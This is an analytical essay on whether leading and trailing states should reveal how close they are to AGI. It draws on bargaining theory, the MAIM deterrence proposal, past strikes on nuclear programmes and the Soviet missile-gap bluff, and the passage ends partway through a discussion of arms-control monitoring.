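# Who Should Disclose First: Leading and Trailing States Near the AGI Threshold

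## What a state reveals when it reveals its distance from AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most cognitive work about as well as capable people. Several companies are openly trying to build one. Many analysts expect the first state with such a system to gain an economic and military advantage over the others, so governments want to know how close their rivals are and may not want to reveal how close they are themselves.

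The states in question are the United States and China. Private companies build most of the systems, but a rival may still count their work as state power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites evidence that Chinese military researchers viewed Google DeepMind this way. A government that wants to tell its rival how close it is to AGI may first have to ask its own companies.

### Distance and gap

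The AGI threshold is the point at which an AI system can do most cognitive work as well as capable humans, and at which rivals expect the balance of power to shift. A state's distance is the time its AI effort would need to reach that threshold. The leader is the state with the shorter distance, and the laggard is its rival. The gap is the difference between their distances. Disclosure means deliberately giving the rival information about one's own distance.

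Suppose one government announces that it is eighteen months from AGI. A rival that privately estimates its own distance at thirty months learns that it is a year behind. If its estimate were twenty months, it would learn that the race is nearly level, and if it were ten, it would learn that it is ahead. Only the rival can calculate the gap, because the announcing government and any third country that hears the announcement don't know the rival's estimate.

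These numbers are forecasts, and the errors add up. If both distances in the example (eighteen months and thirty) could be wrong by six months either way, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to two years. Better measurement would help, but AI is hard to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, contrast it with planes and missiles and expect different parties to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. Most of the progress is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, where outsiders can't see it, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

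Distance and gap also matter for different reasons. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a Washington think tank, divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it while the other does not, and both have it. If nobody speeds up, slows down or interferes, the leader's distance is the time left before it has AGI, and the gap is how long it would then have AGI alone. A rival that is thinking about stopping the leader needs the distance, because that is its deadline. A rival that is wondering whether it could live with coming second cares more about the gap. Eighteen months to go and then a month of monopoly is a very different prospect from eighteen months to go and then three years of it. (CNAS adds a caution that the phases might blur together, if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight.)

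### Two fears

The leader fears provoking a preventive attack, meaning sabotage or force intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger. The laggard may try one if it believes, even wrongly, that it will soon be at the leader's mercy. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will give any state a decisive and lasting advantage, but they argue that the risk of extreme preventive action may rise if American AI development merely looks threatening enough.

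A trailing state worries that disclosure will weaken its bargaining position. A leader that knows its rival is years away from AGI can wait, demand more and concede less. If the news spreads, allies and neutral countries may also revise their view of the trailing state.

Silence is also dangerous, because the rival will guess how close the state is to AGI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, and Washington mistakes this for a surge towards superintelligence and begins carrying out its sabotage plans.

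| | Discloses its distance | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | May gain: the rival bargains with the leader's real strength in view, and stops imagining a still larger lead. May lose: the rival now has a deadline, and a reason to attack before it. | May gain: the rival can't tell how urgent the matter is. May lose: the rival may assume the worst, and the leader gets no bargaining value from a lead that nobody knows about. |
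| Laggard | May gain: the leader has less cause to fear it, to sabotage it or to hurry. May lose: bargaining leverage, and its reputation for strength. | May gain: the leader must allow for the chance that it is close. May lose: the leader may treat it as a threat that it isn't. |

The entries are tendencies, and opposing ones can apply to the same state. AI Frontiers describes a China that puts out false information to look less advanced than it is, and calls this rational because a state that looks harmless is less likely to suffer sabotage. The same state would want to look formidable in negotiations. Factors other than a state's position in the race may also matter. Kreps thinks that democracies may see value in publishing test results to signal restraint or build alliances, while authoritarian states, or any state counting on a temporary advantage, may resist exposure. She also sees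 a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does: a state that opens up while its rival does not may end up at a disadvantage.

### Private information and the commitment problem

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard theory of why such fears can end in fighting. It tries to explain why states ever fight, since war harms both sides and both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it would produce. A LessWrong essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies the theory to AI with two imaginary countries, Strongland and Weakville, where Strongland has an 80% chance of winning. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting does 10 worth of damage to each side, Strongland can expect 70 from a war and Weakville 10. Any peaceful split that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 would therefore leave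 both better off.

One answer is private information, meaning that a state knows things about its own capabilities or resolve that its rival does not. Suppose Weakville has secretly raised its chances of winning to 50%. War is now worth 40 to it, so it will refuse the 15 that Strongland thinks generous. Weakville could tell Strongland about its better odds, but Strongland would have no good reason to believe it, because Weakville would gain by making the same claim with its old odds. Fearon stresses that ignorance alone would not explain a war, since states can talk to each other. The explanation also requires an incentive to misrepresent. Distance from AGI fits this description well. A leader may want to overstate its distance and a laggard to understate it, and a rival learns little from a claim of "eighteen months" that it can't check.

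The other answer is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when nobody is hiding anything. A state that will become stronger cannot bind itself now not to use that strength. Suppose the odds are even today, so that fighting now is worth 40 to the laggard, and both sides know the leader's odds will rise to 90% once it crosses the threshold. War at that point would be worth 80 to the leader, so the laggard could get at most 20 from any later bargain. The leader would promise it 45 permanently to avoid an attack, but two years later it would have no reason to keep that promise, and the laggard knows this. Generous concessions now might help, but two years of a good settlement would hardly make up for decades of a bad one. This is why Fearon traces preventive war between rational states to the commitment problem rather than to the growth of one side's power as such.

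A truthful disclosure solves the information problem if the rival believes it. But it doesn't solve the commitment problem and may make it worse, because the laggard now knows how soon the leader's promises will lose their value. How much this matters depends on which problem is causing the conflict, and both can contribute. Powell (2006) allows that commitment problems may either add to an underlying information problem or be the main cause of a conflict.

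Patell and Guest apply the same reasoning to AI and call it the "power shift problem". How the United States behaves today, while other states can still constrain it, may be poor evidence of how it would behave with overwhelming power. But they argue that a real adversary might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one to threaten other countries' survival, and that each doubt reduces the reassurance the adversary needs. A leader that discloses that it is close to AGI weakens the doubt about whether it is on track, so its rival needs more reassurance.

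### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) turned the threat of preventive attack into a theory of deterrence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and claim that rivals will answer any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. They argue that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate everyone else. Rival states understand this, so they watch each other's projects and will disable any that threatens their survival, by cyberattack if that is enough and perhaps by missile if it isn't. Since every state can foresee this, a bid for dominance does not look worth the risk.

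*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that deterrence is feasible because the AI industry is exposed. Data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. The essay dismisses promises, arguing that Russia would take no comfort from an American pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

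MAIM matters for disclosure because, as Hendrycks and Khoja describe it, a state acts when it perceives a rival's project as an imminent threat. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that is hard to miss, but a state acting under MAIM relies on a belief about how close its rival is to AGI, which can be badly wrong. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, built for much less money than comparable American models, and senior American officials professed surprise, according to AI Frontiers. A superpower that suspects a breakthrough can wait for better information and risk waiting too long, or attack based on the information it has. Worse, each side can conclude that the other is about to attack and that it should strike first.

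Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but reply that it does so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their scheme includes transparency and verification to improve visibility. That seems fair but incomplete. Under MAIM, the information that shows a project is harmless also shows when it has stopped being harmless, so a leading state that disclosed honestly would at some point reveal that its project qualified for sabotage.

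Not everyone accepts that states would behave this way. In the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, Fearon argues that AGI will not free any state from its vulnerability to nuclear weapons, which leaves less reason for extreme measures against whoever gets there first. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out in the same collection that Beijing might prefer to let the Americans go first and then copy them, in which case spying would serve it better than sabotage. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) rates the probability of preventive war as low in absolute terms. A leader deciding what to disclose can't rely too heavily on these arguments, though, because the other government's beliefs matter most. Mueller himself argues that deterrence depends less on the real pace of progress towards the AGI threshold than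 on decision-makers' expectations about it.

### Where the threshold lies

A stated distance from AGI also depends on how AGI is defined, and the two governments may define it differently. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, define it as a system that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with tests adapted from human ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems tested in 2025 fall short of that standard because their abilities are too uneven.

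By September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither named a definition or a test. A Chinese commentary from the same week, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), found that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic used incompatible definitions, and that Chinese developers had taken no part in setting them. It also reported that the model could work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%. Two officials who disagreed only about acceptable reliability could therefore look at the same model and date the threshold quite differently.

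The two states may also be measuring their distance to different end points. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI that it is in Silicon Valley. A government that doesn't organize its AI policy around AGI may never have estimated its distance from it, so its silence could be honest. If the United States says it is eighteen months from one end point and China says it is thirty months from another, subtracting one figure from the other doesn't show how far apart they are. Hendrycks and Khoja think "AGI" is too vacuous a threshold to attach a threat to, and prefer to name an activity that a rival could look for, such as a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation with no human involved. A disclosed date likewise means little unless the state also says what its systems will be able to do by then.

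## Why a leading state may hide its lead

A leading state benefits from waiting, as long as nobody interferes. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that the standard models, including Fearon's, predict that a rising state will not start a war, because peace allows its power to grow. (They add that weak but rising states have sometimes gone to war anyway, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War.) In an AI race, the state with a reason to fight is the laggard, because it is losing ground.

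### Fighting now to avoid a worse peace

Fearon models the commitment problem as two states repeatedly dividing something worth 1 per period. In each period, the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war decides the division in every later period. The rising state's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and a higher p₂ from then on.

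Once it is stronger, the rising state will demand as much as its rival would give up rather than fight. The most it can do beforehand to prevent an attack is to let its rival have everything in the first period. Even then, the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > k(1 − δ)²

where k is the declining state's cost of war and δ is how much a payoff in the next period counts today.

Suppose each state has an even chance of winning a war now, the rising state's chance will go up to 90%, δ is 0.9, and war would reduce the declining state's payoff by 0.5. Fighting now is worth 4.5 to the declining state, which is half of a stream worth 10, minus the 0.5 lost to war. Keeping the peace is worth only 1.45, because it would get everything for one period and 0.05 a period after that. So it attacks, but it would not if its rival's chance were going up only to 55%. The rising state could reach 90% safely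 in eight steps of five points if it compensated the declining state for each small loss as it occurred. Sudden jumps are more dangerous, so a leader that expects AGI to change the balance overnight has more reason to hide its lead than one that expects a gradual change.

The declining state in this model fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack by its rival. The two sides also fully understand each other's motives, so a leader can't remove the danger just by proving that it means no harm. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to break the promise, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though it didn't cause the war by itself.

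He thinks, however, that a rising state may avoid an attack by limiting its new strength or transferring some of it to its rival. He reads the old European custom of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too, as an example of this. To do the same, an AI leader would have to share something like chips or models, which would probably reveal a good deal about its position.

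In the usual examples of preventive war, a strong state attacks a weaker one before it can catch up. In an AI race, the leader may already be the stronger state, in which case the laggard would be attacking from weakness, with worse odds and less to gain. In the example above, where the leader's present chance of winning is 50%, the laggard would fight if the cost of war were below 4. If the leader's chance were 70%, the laggard would fight only if the cost were below 2. The leader's existing strength therefore gives it partial protection. If China were ahead in AI and the United States were the stronger military power, the laggard would be the stronger state, as in the usual examples.

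### When the laggard attacks

A simple rule shows how disclosure could affect the laggard's decision. It is only an illustration. The laggard attacks if

q × s × L > C

where q is its belief, as a probability, that the leader will soon cross the AGI threshold, s is the chance that an attack would work, L is the laggard's loss if the leader crosses, and C is the cost of attacking, retaliation included. Let L be 100, s be 0.6 and C be 30. The laggard then attacks once q passes 0.5.

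Suppose proof of the leader's true position would move q to 0.95 if the leader is close to AGI and to 0.05 if it is far off.

| Laggard's starting belief | Leader's true position | If the leader stays silent | If the leader proves the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.35 | Close | No attack (21 is less than 30) | Attack (57 is more than 30) |
| q = 0.35 | Far off | No attack | No attack |
| q = 0.6 | Close | Attack (36 is more than 30) | Attack |
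| q = 0.6 | Far off | Attack | No attack (3 is less than 30) |

Silence protects a leader that is close to the threshold if its rival doesn't suspect it. If the rival is more suspicious, silence makes an attack more likely, and a leader that is actually far from the threshold benefits from proving that it is far away, if it can. The leader has to choose without knowing q, because q is a belief held by the rival government's officials.

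Disclosure can also change s. Evidence good enough to convince a rival may show where the work happens and what it depends on, which would help a saboteur. Fearon describes a similar bind before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders refused to make real concessions because they believed Japan would not dare to attack, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated a fifty-fifty chance of winning if Japan attacked immediately. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and explaining how it planned to win would have reduced its chances.

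### Openness and suspicion

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, reach a more hopeful result about openness. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in its military rather than from economic growth, and that peace prevails when its rival can see the investment perfectly. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, explains that new weapons take years to become useful, so a more powerful state that sees the project begin can strike before then. The weaker state foresees this and doesn't start the project.

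When investment is hard to detect, a state may be tempted to build a weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is finished. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro give the example of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Saddam Hussein had no nuclear weapons programme but the Bush administration believed that he did. The political scientist David Lake, quoted in a comment under Kocher's essay, objected that the administration was convinced rather than uncertain. His objection to calling this uncertainty is fair, but a state with no weapons programme may still find it very hard to correct a rival's firm but mistaken belief.

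Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that are not arming. The attack rule has the same property. If s rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the laggard attacks once q passes about 0.33, so a silent leader is no longer safe when the laggard's belief is 0.35. If such beliefs are right 35% of the time, nearly two in three of the leaders the laggard attacks were not about to cross the threshold.

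The peaceful half of the result fits AI badly because it depends on deterring an investment before anyone makes it, and companies have already built data centres and trained models, largely to make money. Neither government could cancel that investment to reassure a rival without giving up the economic benefits. The rival would also struggle to tell a commercial project from a military one. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AI's civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. In Kocher's account, the more powerful state makes the threat that keeps the peace, but here the weaker state might have to make it.

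Full transparency would then show the laggard a shift in power it can no longer deter, which is much closer to Fearon's model. Some decisions still lie ahead, such as whether to hand most AI research over to AI systems, and openness about those might work as Debs and Monteiro describe. Their warning about attacks launched on suspicion still applies, because a laggard can be wrong about a commercial project as easily as about a military one.

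### How long silence lasts

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model when a state would attack another that is working on a bomb. The programme has two stages, and the watching state has imperfect intelligence, so in any period it may or may not learn which stage the programme has reached. Without a deal, the watching state waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. News that the programme is still in the first stage resets its suspicion to zero. In the version relevant here, the watching state attacks immediately if it learns that the programme has reached the second stage.

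Suspicion can grow even without news, and Bas and Coe derive a formula for this growth. Suppose the programme has a 20% chance in each period of reaching the second stage, and from there a 10% chance in each period of producing a bomb. After one period without news, the watching state should estimate an 18% chance that the programme has reached the second stage. This estimate rises to 32%, 43% and 52% over the next three silent periods. If the state attacks when its estimate exceeds 50%, as in the rule above, silence prevents an attack only for the first three periods.

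A short second stage changes this. If the programme has a 10% chance of entering the second stage and a 30% chance of finishing it, the estimate never goes above 26%, however long the silence lasts, because a state that had got that far would probably have finished already. A leader that expects a short final stage might therefore be able to stay silent until it reaches AGI. But Bas and Coe assume that everyone learns immediately when a state gets the bomb. If a company could cross the AGI threshold without outsiders knowing, the lack of news couldn't reassure the laggard.

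The nuclear record gives their theory some support. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe examined 219 cases and found preventive attacks in about 6% of those where estimates put a nuclear weapon less than four years away, compared with 1.9% of those where it was further off. States were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when a weapon looked near. The leading state's fear therefore has a basis, but attacks were rare even when a weapon looked near, and the percentages rest on few events.

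An analysis on the Rising Powers Initiative site likewise finds that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to nuclear weapons, then drops sharply once it has them. A state that leads in AI might not see that drop. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that even good ideas from an AGI would have to pass through engineering, factories and military training before they became usable power. The leading state could therefore remain vulnerable for some time after reaching AGI, which would give it a reason to hide that it had done so.

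### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes provide the best record of states deciding whether to destroy a rival's technology before it matures. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) gathered the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack when they thought the target country might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. Fuhrmann and Kreps did not find that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states from attacking, contrary to what earlier scholars had argued.

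Many of the attacks took place in wars already under way. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes two surprise Israeli raids that were not part of an ongoing war, on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. Each country's programme depended on one main facility, and neither country was about to build a bomb. This does not fit well with Bas and Coe's account, in which a state waits until the last moment to attack. Israel seems to have attacked while a single raid could still stop the programme, which suggests that a leading state may have reason to hide its lead well before it is close to AGI.

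Secrecy has sometimes helped the target of an attack. Some Iraqi nuclear sites came through the 1991 Gulf War undamaged, partly because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were. According to a Belfer Center summary, attacks may also drive a programme underground and leave the outside world with a false sense of security.

Iran is the most recent test. Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. According to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before the first attacks, not far short of the 90% needed for a bomb. Inspectors have been unable to determine what has happened to it since. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cited experts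 who thought that key sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing.

In October, Murphy (2026) reported in *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* that the American vice-president, JD Vance, was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in enrichment capacity as a condition for ending the war. In mid-November, inspectors still could not verify Iran's underground plant (*UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant*, International Business Times, 2026). Two rounds of bombing by much stronger states had caused heavy damage without settling how close Iran was to a bomb. A laggard considering an attack on a rival's AI programme should probably set its s well below 1 and expect to know less about the rival afterwards.

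Iraq, Syria and Iran were all weaker than their attackers, and none had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistics cover only such targets, so their finding about retaliation may not extend to nuclear retaliation. Fuhrmann lists governments that considered attacking nuclear-armed states. Some in Washington called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet leaders seriously considered strikes on Chinese facilities in 1969, but neither country carried them out. Iraq came closest to an exception when it fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but it was already at war and the missiles landed far from the reactor.

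### Attacking a nuclear-armed leader

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the United States or China would attack the other's AI programme. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop the programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

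They also warn that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems are evidently in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into war. Most of this gives the leader reason to stay silent, because a detailed and credible disclosure could make foreign officials feel they must act on something they now half dismiss.

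In his chapter, Fearon argues that states will stay vulnerable to nuclear weapons after AGI. To disarm a well-prepared rival in a strike, an attacker would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right and could not realistically test them together. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or even hide some in the attacker's country. North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion despite its tiny economy, and Fearon expects the same logic to hold after AGI.

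This would change the numbers in the attack rule, because a laggard whose nuclear weapons still work loses less if the leader crosses first. If L falls from 100 to 50, s × L is only 30, the same as the cost, and the laggard won't attack even if it is certain that the leader is about to cross. Raising C to 60 to allow for nuclear retaliation, with L still at 100, has the same effect. If Fearon is right, the leader has much less to fear from disclosing its lead, at least from open war.

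His earlier article leaves room for some doubt, though. The declining state there fought to avoid a bad peace, and nuclear weapons are better at preventing an invasion than a bad trade deal. In the chapter, Fearon partly answers this by comparing an intense crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side "bids" by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can hold out even if it is weaker. That should protect a laggard's vital interests but offers much less protection for anything it wouldn't risk a nuclear war over.

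The laggard might also reject Fearon's analysis. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Fearon accepts that a faster arrival of AGI could raise the risk of panicked responses.

The laggard could also use cyberattacks, sabotage or assassinations. These may remain covert, which makes them harder to deter by threatening punishment, according to the collection editors' summary of Karl Mueller's chapter. Suppose covert sabotage has only a 20% chance of working but costs the laggard just 5. With L at 100, it becomes worthwhile once q passes 0.25, so even the leader that was safe staying silent at q = 0.35 would have to expect it. The leader probably has more reason to fear this kind of attack, which is also the first resort under MAIM, than open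 war.

### Would clarity help?

Sarah Kreps thinks that keeping rivals uncertain is the greater danger. In her chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she calls the period before AGI a "pre-AGI zone", in which states are deeply unsure of one another's capabilities, intentions and limits. The longer it lasts, she argues, the more likely they are to miscalculate. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba while knowing little about each other. She therefore prefers a fast and fairly open move to AGI over a slow and secretive one.

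In Kreps's view, companies would need to publish only test results, computing power figures and model descriptions for other governments to follow progress and adjust their expectations. She also hopes that AGI itself would make the rivalry more stable by helping leaders foresee how a sanction or blockade might escalate. Even rivals with different assumptions could compare forecasts and notice where they were misreading each other.

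The Cuban missile crisis fits her argument poorly. It began in 1962 when American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction, and Washington acted because it could see the shift in power coming while it could still stop it. In Fearon's model, too, preventive wars can occur without uncertainty. Brundage also objects to the speed, because he expects a fast race to make companies and governments cut corners on safety.

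Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of ambiguity for openness to shorten. Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to right, openness would have less ambiguity to remove and would be more likely to reveal an imminent shift.

Her case is strongest when the leader is far from the threshold but its rival fears it is close, so the best time to start publishing such indicators is early. A leader still years away could calm a suspicious rival at little risk to itself. As it got closer, the same indicators would begin to reveal when it would reach the threshold, and if it stopped publishing them then, its rival would surely notice.

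## Why a trailing state may hide how far behind it is

A trailing state that admits how far behind it is loses bargaining leverage. If it also proves the gap in detail, it shows the leader where pressure would hurt most. And if the evidence suggests it is catching up quickly, the leader may decide to stop it.

### Lost leverage

A leader that thinks its rival is only a few months behind has reason to settle soon, because its advantage won't last. The trailing state would therefore like the leader to overestimate its progress, at least in negotiations, and staying silent is the easiest way to let that happen.

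*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) shows that, in a large class of models, states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact military strength, even though this creates a risk of war. The two states in these models start with nothing to hide. Each invests in military capacity, then they bargain in a crisis, and if they fail to agree, they fight a war whose outcome depends on what each has built.

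An invented example shows one way this can happen. Two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. One state can secretly spend 10 on a weapons programme. War is worth 40 to that state if it has the programme and 20 if it doesn't. If the rival were sure the programme existed, it would offer 40 to avoid a war, so the state would do better to skip the programme, save the 10 and still receive the 40. If the rival were sure there was no programme, it would offer only 20, and the state would do better to build one and fight. The rival therefore can't be sure either way. The state ends up building the programme half the time, the rival offers 40 half the time, and a quarter of disputes end in war.

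A state without the programme gets 30 on average if it stays silent but only 20 if it proves that it is weak. It never fights, because it will accept either offer. War happens when the rival mistakes a strong state for a weak one. A weak state can therefore profit from uncertainty while its rival and stronger states bear most of the risk. The example fits AI only partly, since a government can choose whether to fund a secret project but not whether the research succeeds.

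In *Arms races and arms control*, Kydd (2000) models arms races as arising when two states have a conflict of interest and it is unclear whether at least one of them can bear the strain of higher military spending. A state that would soon have to drop out of a race has an obvious reason to hide its weakness, although Kydd does not claim that states do this on purpose. His model also suggests that a state can't hide its weakness forever, because an arms race reduces uncertainty about who is stronger. He finds that this may even make war less likely.

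### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tried to exploit this kind of uncertainty in the late 1950s. In August 1957 it successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and on 4 October it used a version of it to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. Within days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told an American journalist that his country had all the rockets it needed. In November 1959 he claimed that a single factory had made 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year, and he later said that the country was producing missiles like sausages. His son Sergei recalled asking how he could say this when they had only two or three, and Khrushchev replying that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it.

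The R-7 was a great achievement but a poor weapon. It needed a huge launch site and many hours of preparation, and the Soviet Union put only about four into service while it worked on a better missile. American intelligence estimates from 1957 and 1958 allowed for as many as 500 Soviet ICBMs by the early 1960s. President Eisenhower was sceptical, partly because U-2 spy planes had not found the missiles, but the flights were secret, so he couldn't explain his doubts to the public. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election, which he won.

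Khrushchev gained something from his boasts. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin. They refused but agreed to a conference of foreign ministers in 1959, and Eisenhower invited him to visit the United States that September. He also hoped to save money, and in January 1960 he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 1.2 million men, arguing that missiles made such large forces unnecessary.

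Khrushchev's boasts also helped cause an American build-up. NATO agreed in December 1957 to accept American intermediate-range missiles in Europe, some of which went to Turkey. Eisenhower accelerated the long-range missile programmes, and Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles in March 1961, although his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February that he saw no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. The armed services would have wanted many of these anyway, but Khrushchev had made it much easier to argue for them. In July 1961 he suspended his troop cuts and increased military spending, so the bluff was no longer saving him money.

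Satellites exposed the weakness after an American spy satellite first returned film in August 1960. The official estimate was 50 to 100 Soviet ICBM launchers in June 1961 and 10 to 25 by September, which was still too high. On 21 October, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told businessmen in Virginia that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. He added that the United States could see enough behind the Iron Curtain not to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value. The administration wanted to reassure its allies and discourage Khrushchev from pressing harder over Berlin, although he had dropped his latest deadline four days earlier.

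In May 1962, seven months after the speech, Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba. He planned 40 launchers for missiles that could reach much of the United States from there. During the crisis that October, the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen ICBMs, while the United States had more than 150, plus over 100 missiles on submarines.

Historians disagree about how much the exposure mattered. Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau at the time, later argued that Soviet leaders must have been most frightened that the Americans now knew the United States was ahead. On that view, Khrushchev needed a quick replacement for a bluff that no longer worked. Others stress the defence of Cuba, which American-backed exiles had invaded in April 1961. Khrushchev's memoirs give this as his main reason, but add that the missiles would have helped to equalize the balance of power.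 The American missiles in Turkey also angered him. He had always known that his country was behind, so the speech explains at most why he felt he could no longer wait for his own ICBMs.

The bluff seems to have done the Soviet Union more harm than good. It gave Moscow about four years of prestige and some high-level meetings, but it did not get the Western powers out of Berlin. It led to a larger American arsenal, and Washington chose when to make Soviet weakness public. A state trailing in AI would also have to consider how long it could keep up the pretence.

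### Exposed weaknesses

A state that proves how far behind it is may also reveal what is holding it back. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on shipments of advanced chips. American supporters of export controls quoted this as evidence that the controls were working. To prove it was thirty months from AGI, a government might have to reveal much more, such as how many chips it had, how often they failed and which foreign parts it couldn't replace. The leader could then tighten its controls on those parts. CNAS recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and make sure that American technology does not aid China's AI development, and Chinese data on those inputs would help with both.

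Lindsey (2015) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that strong and weak states alike may keep military information to themselves because a rival can use it to fight better. They may do so even when they could prove their strength easily and credibly, as he notes soldiers and leaders have often been able to do. For example, China sent troops into Korea secretly in late 1950. Entering openly in force might have persuaded the United Nations forces to stop advancing, but China would have lost the advantage of surprise.

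Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, apply similar reasoning to inspections. They ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons even when doing so would save both sides money. They argue that fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere, but the inspectors might then see more than the state wants them to.

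In their model, one state may arm, and the other may respond by attacking or by arming too. A deal has to satisfy two conditions. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must catch cheating often enough to make it unprofitable. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. The first condition, in slightly simplified notation, is

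δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c

where τ is the chance of detecting an attempt to arm in any one period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, c is its cost and G is the gain from success. S is the surplus that the deal creates by avoiding a conflict, and δ is again how much a payoff in the next period counts today. The left side is the reward that a cheat should expect to lose, and the right side is what it should expect to gain.

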